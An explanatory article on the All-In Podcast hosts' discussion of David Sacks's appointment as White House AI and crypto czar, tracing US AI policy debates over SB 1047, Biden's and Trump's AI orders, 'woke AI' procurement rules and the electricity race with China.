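# The All-In Podcast on David Sacks's appointment as White House AI and crypto czar

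## The podcast, David Sacks and the job Trump announced

The All-In Podcast is a weekly American talk show about business, technology and politics. Its four hosts, Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, are venture capitalists, who invest in young companies in return for a share of them. They started the show in March 2020. On 5 December 2024, a month after winning the presidential election, Donald Trump named Sacks his "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar". Americans use "czar" informally for an official who coordinates one area of policy across many departments. Sacks took up the post when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and left it in March 2026. He continued to appear on the show while he held the post.

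The hosts call one another "besties", and All-In bills them as "industry veterans, degenerate gamblers & besties". Axios (2026) put the audience at hundreds of thousands of listeners.

### The hosts, and how Sacks came to Trump

Calacanis, an entrepreneur and angel investor, moderates the show. In late 2024 he regularly opposed Sacks in political arguments; in January 2025 he spoke wistfully of their "great battles" on air, according to a machine-made transcript from Speak AI. He has remained the dissenter among the hosts. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, described him as a frequent critic of Trump on Iran and inflation who shares his co-hosts' view of AI as revolutionary. Friedberg runs The Production Board, a holding company for food, farming and life-science businesses, and covers science on the show. His main political concern was the national debt, which he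 had warned about on the show for years. Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive who founded the investment firm Social Capital, backed Trump in 2024 and helped raise money for him.

Sacks was PayPal's chief operating officer in its early years, alongside Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. He then founded the workplace-messaging company Yammer, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion, and later the venture firm Craft Ventures. He was the most active Republican of the four hosts, though a fairly recent one in presidential politics. He gave money to Mitt Romney in 2012 and Hillary Clinton in 2016. In 2023 he supported Ron DeSantis and held a fundraiser for Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

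Sacks settled on Trump in the summer of 2024. In June he held a fundraiser at his house in San Francisco, with Palihapitiya as co-host. About 100 people came, and tickets cost $50,000, or $300,000 with extras. The Western Journal's *San Francisco Tech Mogul Goes All-In for Trump* reported that, by Sacks's own count, the event raised $12 million against a target of $5 million. The hosts then discussed the evening on the podcast. According to All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E183* (2024), Palihapitiya found Trump polite and sharp in person, unlike his portrayal in the media.

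Trump came on the show on 20 June 2024. According to the show notes for All-In's *In conversation with President Trump* (2024), they discussed taxes, tariffs, the debt, Ukraine, Israel, abortion, China and immigration, including the recruitment of foreign talent. The notes list no separate segment on AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks said at a Washington event in July 2025 that he had never expected to go into government until Trump came on All-In. In January 2025, he had told his co-hosts that he had been helping with the transition, had not known there would be such a role, and accepted it when Trump's team offered it. The two accounts are broadly compatible, but neither explains whose idea it was to put AI and cryptocurrency under one adviser.

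### Trump's statement, clause by clause

Trump (2024) began his three-paragraph announcement, *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump*, by saying that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" in AI and cryptocurrency, the digital money and tokens that people trade without the backing of a central bank. Sacks was to make America "the clear global leader in both areas". Trump did not say how leadership would be measured or mention any risk from AI.

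When Trump named Sacks, federal AI policy included an executive order on AI safety that President Biden had signed in October 2023. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. Bloomberg's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024) described the order as a set of security and privacy protections that also required developers to safety-test new models. The main concern was frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Trump had promised to repeal the order, and did so on his first day back in office. The Biden administration had also imposed export controls, which limit the sale or supply of technology to other countries, to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China.

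Congress had passed no general law on AI, and states had begun to write their own. The bill that mattered most to Silicon Valley was California's SB 1047, on the safety of the largest models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The dispute was partly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because developers have little control over how others use a model after its release. Federal law can override state law (preemption), but this generally requires Congress to act, and a president's adviser cannot do it alone.

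Trump also said Sacks would protect free speech online and steer the country away from "Big Tech bias and censorship". In 2024 Republicans mostly used such language about social media companies that removed posts or suspended accounts, and Bloomberg noted that Sacks often complained of "woke" interests muzzling unpopular opinions. Critics make the same complaint about chatbots, using the term "woke AI" for models they think developers have built to favour progressive political views. Trump did not use that phrase or say how an adviser would change the conduct of private companies. Sacks connected the complaint about censorship to AI seven weeks later, when he explained Trump's new AI order on the podcast.

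The crypto clause is the most definite part of the statement. Sacks was to work on "a legal framework" that would give the industry the clarity it had asked for. It was unclear whether a given token fell under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investments such as shares, or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which most of the industry preferred. The statement includes no request for a comparable law on AI.

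Finally, Sacks would lead what Trump called the Presidential Council of Advisors for Science and Technology. The council, actually named the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), brings together scientists and technology executives to advise the president, but it cannot regulate anyone. Sacks became co-chair with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks still had that seat after his time as czar ran out, and by then Friedberg had joined the council too.

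Trump spent the rest of the statement on Sacks's career. He listed All-In alongside PayPal, Yammer and Craft Ventures, and called it "the top podcast in Tech".

### What the post let him do

No such office existed when Trump announced it. Axios' *Trump names Musk ally David Sacks "AI & crypto czar"* pointed out that this left Sacks's place in the government and his authority unclear. Bloomberg expected him to be a liaison between Trump, Congress and the agencies, and Nover, in *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*, thought the hard part would be coordinating "a sprawling bureaucracy". In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published in May 2025, his title is "Special Advisor for AI and crypto".

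An adviser of this kind cannot issue a regulation, spend a department's budget or order its head to do anything. He can draft and recommend, and the president or the departments then decide. Sacks described the procedure on the podcast of 24 January 2025, the day after Trump signed three orders in his field. The crypto order set up a working group, with Sacks in the chair and the Treasury secretary and the head of the SEC among its members. The group would make recommendations, and the departments would carry them out. The AI order called for an AI Action Plan, the administration's overall AI policy, which the White House published in July 2025. Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, were to lead that work together, so Sacks's formal role was stronger in crypto than in AI.

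Sacks could not yet use even these powers. He told his co-hosts that he had not finished the government's ethics checks, and that until he did, he was in "listening mode" and could not shape policy.

Sacks's formal powers are probably a poor guide to his influence, since so much of it came from access to Trump. The best evidence is from spring 2026, when he had left the job and was an outside adviser with a seat on PCAST. The White House was considering a 90-day government review of frontier models before release, and Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected to the delay, according to Basu. Sacks's successor has a firmer base in government. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported in October that Trump had given the job to his director of national intelligence, a post that requires Senate confirmation.

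Sacks was a special government employee, a legal category for temporary government workers. The law caps their work at 130 days in any 365-day period, and a day counts if the employee is paid for it or does more than trivial tasks, as Senator Warren's office (2025) explained in a letter about his hours. The Daily Beast portrayed the administration as stretching the rule by reading it to allow 130 nonconsecutive days. The wording seems to allow that, since it counts days within a year. It is harder to determine how many days Sacks actually worked.

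The status meant that Sacks needed no Senate confirmation, did not have to publish his assets or sell them, and could stay at Craft Ventures. He had said on the podcast shortly before that a "key man" clause would probably rule out a full-time government job. Such clauses protect a fund's investors if a named partner stops giving the fund his time. He had to stay out of decisions that could affect his own holdings, but a White House waiver loosened that restriction for crypto in March 2025, as The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* reported.

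### First reactions

Opinion in the technology industry split immediately, and much of it was about Sacks personally. Axios quoted Robert Salvador, the head of the software company DigiBuild, who could not "think of a better person", and Paul Graham, a well-known investor and writer, who called Sacks "an awful person". The quoted parts of their posts didn't mention AI. A few months earlier, investors had fought on social media over allegations that Sacks had mistreated the founder of a company he had backed.

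The worry about rivals had more substance. Goldman (2024) noted in *OpenAI's nightmare* that Craft Ventures had invested in xAI, Musk's AI company, and that Sacks had mocked its competitor OpenAI on the podcast the month before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, congratulated Sacks on X, and Musk replied with a laughing emoji. Goldman also found Sacks harder to predict than his reputation suggested. In posts he has reportedly deleted, Sacks favoured faster technological progress but found "something unsettling" in OpenAI's mission to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of work. He wrote that if the mission might succeed, it was "a reason for concern". These posts do not fit the picture of a simple champion of the industry, although his record gave people good grounds to expect one.

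### The episodes

Five episodes between the announcement and the end of January 2025 contain most of what the hosts, their guests and Sacks said about the job in its first weeks.

| Episode | Who took part | What bears on AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Calacanis and Friedberg, with the investors Gavin Baker and Joe Lonsdale | News of the appointment, in an opening added later; deregulation in general; AI competition with China |
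| 13 December 2024 | Guest Keith Rabois, an investor; Sacks absent | Trump's appointees; the law forcing a sale or ban of TikTok |
| 20 December 2024 | Calacanis, Friedberg and Palihapitiya, with Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box | What Sacks should do; the Biden AI order; SB 1047 |
| 24 January 2025 | Calacanis, Friedberg and Palihapitiya, with the investor Thomas Laffont; Sacks near the end | Sacks on the three orders; electricity for AI; Stargate, a $500 billion AI investment project |
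| 31 January 2025 | Guest Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of Uber; Sacks from the fourteenth minute | The Chinese AI company DeepSeek; the race with China; chips reaching China through Singapore |

The dates can differ by a day, since the feed of All-In (2024) lists the first episode under 7 December. The notes for All-In's *Trump's Cabinet, Google's Quantum Chip, Apple's Flop, TikTok, State of VC* (2024) list no segment on AI policy. Sacks's part in the first January episode came at the end of a long show, starting at 1:47:40 in the notes from All-In (2025). A week later he was there for the whole discussion of DeepSeek.

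The available transcripts are unedited software output and identify speakers only by number, so a reader has to work out who is talking from how the others address him. "Sacks" appears as "Sachs" or "Saxx", and some errors change the meaning. On 24 January Sacks called the Biden AI order a "monstrosity of burdensome regulation", and moments later the transcript has him saying it "wasn't necessarily burdensome". He almost certainly said "was unnecessarily burdensome". Short quotations from the show are therefore more reliable for their general meaning than for their exact wording.

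Sacks missed all three December episodes. Calacanis and Friedberg had already finished recording the first when the news came out, so they taped a short opening in which they read from Trump's post and congratulated "our boy", according to Speak AI's *New SEC Chair, Bitcoin, xAI Supercomputer, UnitedHealth CEO murder*. Baker and Lonsdale later spoke in favour of cutting regulation, but they were talking about Trump's government as a whole, not the appointment.

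It is less certain whether Sacks took part in the Holiday Spectacular, a year-end special that the podcast released on 25 December. Summify, another automated service, lists Levie among the guests but doesn't make clear whether Sacks was there. When Sacks returned for the first January episode, recorded on 23 January, Calacanis greeted him with "61 days without my bestie". Counting back 61 days gives 23 November, which would mean Sacks missed the special, but Calacanis was joking and may not have counted carefully.

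In December, listeners had to rely on other people's guesses about what Sacks would do on AI. Levie, whom Friedberg described as a supporter of the Democratic ticket, gave the fullest one on 20 December in Speak AI's *DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google's AI comeback*. He thought Sacks was "a very strong" choice on AI.

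## What the hosts and Sacks said about deregulating AI

Levie liked the appointment because he expected Sacks to lean against regulation, an approach Levie thought was right while AI was still young. Two weeks earlier, in an episode recorded before the news came out, the show's guests had argued against federal rules in general.

### Deregulation in general

On 6 December Gavin Baker compared the United States to Microsoft before Satya Nadella became chief executive, saying that both were hugely privileged and badly run, and could start winning just by dropping their worst habits. His main example was a $42 billion federal programme for rural broadband, which he said had built nothing because of the government's own regulations. Joe Lonsdale said there were more than a million federal rules and wanted a system that would make officials defend each one with data. Baker suggested that rules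 should lapse after five years unless someone renewed them. In Speak AI's transcript, Friedberg argued that the national debt would become manageable if deregulation helped the economy grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year.

This argument applies only partly to AI models. Baker and Lonsdale were complaining about old rules that had accumulated on physical building projects. Frontier models had hardly any rules of their own in 2024, and the dispute was about whether to write the first ones. Baker's five-year limit might have suited such rules, since it would keep an early mistake from becoming permanent.

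### Levie's case against SB 1047

On 20 December, Friedberg asked Levie how he had reacted, as the head of a software company, to the Biden administration's AI proposals and to California's bill. Friedberg described the bill as a constraint based on the number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training.

Levie had opposed SB 1047. He argued that if each state took its own approach, companies would face up to fifty sets of rules. He also disliked the bill's reasoning, which he thought treated progress in AI as inherently risky, and said that successive drafts "ratcheted up" the consequences for developers.

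Levie then argued that if a developer is liable for what people do with its model, every release, even a small update, adds to its legal risk. He wondered whether Mark Zuckerberg would still want to release the next version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Companies would first put each model through "a whole council", in Speak AI's transcript (he may have said "counsel", meaning lawyers), for fear that the government might sue them for hundreds of millions of dollars because one person had misused it. He said this would slow a market in which five or six developers were competing hard. Levie had a stake in that competition, since Box builds on other companies' models.

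Nobody on the panel argued against deregulating AI. Calacanis moved on to crypto, where he did want some basic consumer protection, such as customer identity checks.

### What the bill required

Friedberg had the measure wrong. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It set no parameter threshold. Models with the same number of parameters can take very different amounts of computation to train, depending on how much data is used. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6 per cent of the threshold. The bill also attached duties to the largest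 models rather than capping their size.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other harms of similar severity. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

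Levie was therefore right that companies would have needed a review before each release, including updated versions, but they would have done the reviews themselves. The bill's nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds and had no say over individual releases.

Levie overstated the liability risk. Under SB 1047, one person's misuse of a model would not have made its developer liable unless the state also showed that the developer had broken one of its duties, most of which amounted to taking "reasonable care". As thezvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047*, this is the ordinary common-law standard, and no developer had to prove its model safe. The civil penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model with $100 million in computation costs, that is $10 million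 and then $30 million. Levie's "hundreds of millions" would have required a far more expensive model, a repeat offence or a large award of damages, which the attorney general could also seek.

His worry about Llama was better founded. Under the bill, a developer's duties extended to many copies modified by others, and Meta cannot supervise or recall a model once the public has downloaded it. Meta would have had to judge in advance what others might do with it. The bill did not require Meta to shut down copies outside its control, but a cautious company might still have kept its largest models closed.

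The bill's drafting history mostly contradicts the "ratchet" claim. An early version, as summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, let developers make a "positive safety determination" if they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability. By June 2024 they had to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and in the final text they had to take reasonable care. The legislature also dropped a planned state division for frontier models and based penalties on computing costs alone. But the June amendments tightened the bill in some ways, removing an exemption for some models and adding outside audits from 2028, which the final bill brought forward to 2026.

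### The case for the bill, and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener carried the bill, and one of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research group focused on catastrophic AI risks. The fullest statement of their case is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June. It begins with an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that their employers had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that corporate governance would not be enough to correct this. The committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous". The bill did not apply to startups unless they could spend $100 million on computing, and its risk assessments broadly matched what the big developers already claimed to do.

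If the last point is true, the bill would have placed little burden on careful companies and mainly constrained those tempted to cut corners under competitive pressure. That is a direct answer to Levie, who saw the race between five or six developers purely as a benefit. The answer is weaker for open-weight models, because the bill would have burdened even careful companies that release them.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Musk's support complicates the view that the dispute was between Silicon Valley and its regulators, or between Trump's allies and his opponents.

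Newsom shared Levie's concern for innovation, but his main objection in the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Someone with these objections may want rules that are broader in some respects, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a successor, a transparency law aimed at "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

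### The "monstrosity" and its repeal

In All-In's *Trump's First Week* on 24 January 2025, Sacks called the Biden AI order a burdensome "monstrosity", said it was 100 pages long, and reminded his co-hosts that they had discussed it on the show before he had the job. A month earlier, Levie had told them that the order lacked "a lot of teeth" and mostly asked officials to watch and study the field. He had also praised Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, as technically strong and not in favor of overregulation.

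Levie's description fits the text better. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of small type, or more than 100 in ordinary typescript, so Sacks was about right on the length. But most of those pages are instructions to federal departments to write guidelines, build testing tools or report on risks. The entry in the policy database AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists the order as applying mainly to government.

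The main requirement that Biden's executive order placed on AI developers was to report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training runs, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Companies also had to disclose very large computing clusters. These provisions did not let officials block a release.

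Friedberg's point about parameters has some basis. The order defined the models of concern as those that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The duty to report, however, depended on the amount of computing used in training. It started at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. SB 1047 also used 10^26, and the Assembly committee's staff wrote in June 2024 that models in that class were not yet known to exist. For its first months, the reporting duty probably affected few companies, if any, beyond those planning such models.

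Sacks could reasonably have objected to where Biden's order might lead. Biden had used a national defence law to get information from software companies and told officials to consider making some AI guidelines compulsory for operators of critical infrastructure. Sacks also thought the order pushed political values into AI, which is part of the argument over "woke AI".

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, but this did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it. Trump's AI order of 23 January (Federal Register, 2025) therefore required Sacks and his two partners on the AI Action Plan to review every policy, regulation and other action that had followed from Biden's. Sacks said the plan was meant to find out what "the industry actually needs" to make America first in AI. That focus made companies likely to supply much of the answer, and his description did not mention the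 public's need for protection.

### The Action Plan and the fight over state laws

The first policy section of the plan, released in July 2025, was about removing "red tape and onerous regulation". The administration would ask businesses which federal rules held AI back, then have agencies revise or repeal them. Agencies were also to weigh a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend discretionary AI funding. In the All-In episode *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*, Sacks summed up this part as getting the red tape out of the way to "let our geniuses cook". He added that the government would monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". The plan provided for federal experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so it kept part of Biden's programme but dropped the compulsory reports.

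Levie's complaint about fifty sets of rules proved the hardest to act on, because overriding state laws depended on Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some of their money from the $42 billion broadband programme that Baker had mocked on the podcast. Sacks and Michael Kratsios were to draft a federal law that would override state laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

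The order could put pressure on the states, but it could not cancel their laws, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By July, the proposals in Congress included a discussion draft with transparency and security-testing provisions for frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A single national standard would meet Levie's objection to a patchwork, but it would not have to be weak, and people who agree on preemption can disagree about what should replace the state laws.

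### Mythos and the review before release

Anthropic's highly capable new model, Mythos, alarmed the White House enough in May 2026 that officials considered the 90-day review, which Sacks opposed from outside the government. Basu reported that he and industry leaders argued that three months was far too long in this field and could slow American companies while China raced ahead.

Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service describes a voluntary scheme in which a developer gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive it. Officials use classified tests of a model's ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks to decide whether it qualifies. The scheme requires no licence and gives the government no veto. The researchers warned that it would have gaps if a major developer stayed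 out, if officials defined the qualifying models too narrowly, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

They also noted that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. Trump's scheme goes further in one respect, because it asks companies to hand over their models for the government to test, whereas Biden's required them to report the results of their own tests. But companies can refuse Trump's request, and his scheme's focus on cybersecurity is narrower than Biden's, which also covered biological weapons and loss of human control.

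Besides voluntary measures, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the same report. Developers may find such an order harder to plan for than a published rule with a known threshold.

### Sacks in September 2026

The argument changed again when AI developers began to ask for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies coordinate a slowdown and that the government exempt their safety talks from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Sacks replied that they were free to slow down on their own. In a post quoted by Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he wrote that the simplest way for them to avoid creating superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to build it. He rejected the antitrust exemption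 as permission to "form a cartel". He also opposed any approval process that would replace product liability, the law under which makers pay for the harm their defective products cause.

Sacks now offered liability as the main safeguard, which is hard to reconcile with the case Levie had made for him, because Levie had feared that liability would stop Zuckerberg from releasing Llama. Product liability can also be stricter than SB 1047 was. Constantin points to the European Union, which from 9 December 2026 treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Under either product liability or SB 1047, a company that fears a ruinous lawsuit will consult its lawyers before release, although a defender of Sacks could argue that general law applied after harm is less intrusive than special duties before release.

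凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg interview with Sacks, reports that he also favoured limited standards for transparency and auditing, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. SB 1047 had required annual independent audits and published safety plans. Sacks still did not support that bill, which also regulated releases, but by September 2026 he was closer to parts of it than his January 2025 statements suggested.

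Sacks remained dismissive of the fears behind such proposals. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Two days later, he blamed advocacy campaigns and media coverage for the public's concern (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*). Founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week were delighted with the White House's approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*.

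### Whether to wait for harm

Most of these disputes are about whether governments can safely wait for AI to do serious harm before they regulate it. Levie and Sacks thought early rules would probably be bad. Newsom's veto message gives them some support, since a threshold based on computing power could miss a small but dangerous model. As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet used a frontier model for the kind of mass-casualty weapons attack that SB 1047's supporters feared. But two years without one is little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, particularly when the models have become much more capable in that time.

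The downside of regulating early is also uncertain. Anthropic, a Californian company, produced Mythos within months of SB 53 taking effect, so light transparency rules do not stop progress. But SB 1047 was much stricter, and Mythos is little evidence of how that bill would have affected Llama.

Liability is a poor remedy for the worst cases, because damages cannot undo mass deaths and no company can pay more than it has. Some people who work on AI think such cases are likely enough to act on now. Employees of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in July 2026 (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). In September, a researcher who had just left Anthropic said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). These insiders may be mistaken. The White House's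 reaction to Mythos is harder to discount, because officials had political reasons to wait but still considered a 90-day review because of what the model could do.

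## What they said about "woke AI" and the race with China

On the podcast of 24 January 2025, Sacks said Trump's AI order was about political bias as well as deregulation: "We want AI models to be as politically unbiased as possible." He wasn't sure whether the order contained the phrase "woke AI" (it doesn't), but he said that was "basically what it's talking about".

### From Gemini to the January order

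Sacks came to the subject while discussing the order on PCAST, the science council. He said the order was about returning to truth-telling and getting away from "woke science". Calacanis then recommended Friedberg for the council. Nobody in All-In's recording asked Sacks how the government would tell whether a model was unbiased.

The White House's AI order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has one sentence on the matter, in its statement of purpose. It states that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" to keep its lead. The order defines neither term and assigns no agency to enforce them. Government Technology remarked at the time that the meaning was unclear.

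The hosts had made this complaint a year earlier. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazis, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. The notes from All-In (2024) list a segment of nearly half an hour on the question "Is Google too woke to function". Notescast's *E167* (2024), an unsigned summary, reports that the speakers blamed a biased company culture and suggested remedies including citations, arguments for and against, and a choice for users between raw and filtered answers.

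Google could do all of those things by itself, and it was already under pressure to act. Its parent company, Alphabet, lost $90 billion in market value, and co-founder Sergey Brin admitted that "we definitely messed up", which he blamed mostly on poor testing (Fortune, 2024). Google's chief executive called the results "totally unacceptable" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*). Gemini is therefore good evidence that developers can build a political preference into a product, but it does little to show that customers need the government to remove it.

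Gemini's image generator is also an awkward example of bias added to a neutral system. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* explained that image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes, so companies adjust the output to counter them. Google's adjustment produced plain errors when the request was about history, but without any adjustment the pictures would still have had a slant from the training data.

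### What the July order requires

Trump turned the complaint about "woke AI" into a purchasing rule on 23 July 2025, the day All-In co-hosted an AI event in Washington. Under the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if it meets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means the model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate its answers in favour of "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

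Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company can meet that transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model), its specifications or its test results, and the order tells officials to avoid demanding the model's weights. If a company breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

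The budget office had 120 days to explain the details and took about three weeks longer. It issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December. The guidance directs companies that want federal contracts to measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model’s political*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gave its contracting staff instructions in May.

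Much of what the government does with these models has little to do with politics. Lawfare mentions summarising reports, delivering benefits and, reportedly, reviewing protocols for clinical trials. The truthfulness requirement is probably the more useful half of the order for that work.

### Can anyone measure neutrality?

Research partly supports Sacks's factual claims. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents, including Democrats, saw nearly all the leading models as left-leaning. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted.

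*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used a different test and got a milder result. Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checked whether they helped equally well with both. The scores for even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), 96 for Grok 4 (xAI), 95 and 94 for two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 (OpenAI) and 66 for Llama 4 (Meta). Anthropic was comparing its own models with its rivals' and used a Claude model as the grader, so the small differences at the top mean little. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

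Because the two tests measure different things, a model can help both sides equally and still strike readers as left-wing. A truthful answer may also look partisan where the evidence favours one side. The order doesn't specify which test should count. Its list of DEI concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are also subjects of academic research. A company could reasonably wonder whether summarising this research would count as truth-seeking or as promoting dogma.

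Another objection concerns free speech. Senator Edward Markey raised it with the big AI companies when he urged them to resist the order. American law gives the government wide freedom to choose what it buys, but much less freedom to use a contract to control what a supplier says elsewhere. The order applies only to purchases, but companies often sell the government much the same models as everyone else, and the cheapest way to satisfy a federal customer may be to change the model for all users.

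Sacks answered that the order was a decision about what the government would buy. He also wrote on X that when officials wanted a definition of "woke", he had sent them to Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist. That did little to reassure critics who feared that the party in power would define neutrality. In an October 2025 interview with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks said his deeper worry was "Orwellian" AI that distorts the truth to serve the people in power, which is also what his critics worry his order could lead to.

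The order's examples of bias all come from the left, although there had been a conspicuous case from the right two weeks earlier. In early July 2025, Grok praised Hitler after xAI had instructed it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Days later, the Defense Department awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to xAI and three other companies. The July order lets officials make exceptions for national security systems.

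The demand for neutrality is formally consistent with deregulation. In the order, published in the Federal Register, Trump wrote that Washington should be "hesitant" about regulating how models sold to private customers work. Sacks's allies also linked the two aims by arguing that some regulation might itself make models less truthful. Trump used this argument in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, claiming that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to give false results. But a contract that penalises "ideological" answers exposes government vendors to the kind of legal risk that Levie had feared from SB 1047.

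### Friedberg's terawatts

On 6 December, before the hosts could discuss Sacks's appointment, Friedberg compared electricity capacity in the United States and China. He called its growth the most critical measure and said people talked about it too little. According to Speak AI's transcript, he said the United States would go from 1 terawatt to 2 while China went "from, I think, 2 to 8". A terawatt is about the output of a thousand large nuclear reactors. He gave no source or end date for these figures, but expected China to have three or four times America's capacity in ten years.

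Friedberg's starting figures for generating capacity were too low, especially for China. At the end of 2024, the United States had about 1.3 terawatts and China about 3.35. China added roughly 0.43 terawatts that year, and at that pace it would reach 8 terawatts in about eleven years. The United States, adding about 0.05 terawatts a year, would need about fourteen years to reach 2 terawatts, even if it closed no old plants. Friedberg was therefore right about the direction, and his end figures are plausible for the second half of the 2030s.

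Comparing capacity exaggerates the gap somewhat, because much of what China is adding is solar and wind power, which run well below their maximum most of the time. China generated about 2.3 times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. Friedberg made the difference look much larger on 24 January, when he read out 1,600 terawatt-hours for the United States and 9,000 for China from a slide by the investor Thomas Laffont. Laffont had just said that the chart showed net additions, and the figures match growth since 1985 rather than total output, which is about 4,400 terawatt-hours for the United States.

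Calacanis said there was "only one way for us to win", which was to build more nuclear power plants. Laffont agreed that America could not catch up without them, and Friedberg wanted emergency declarations to clear away the regulations. Palihapitiya was more cautious, saying that China had decades of practice at building reactors quickly and safely, while the United States had hardly built any.

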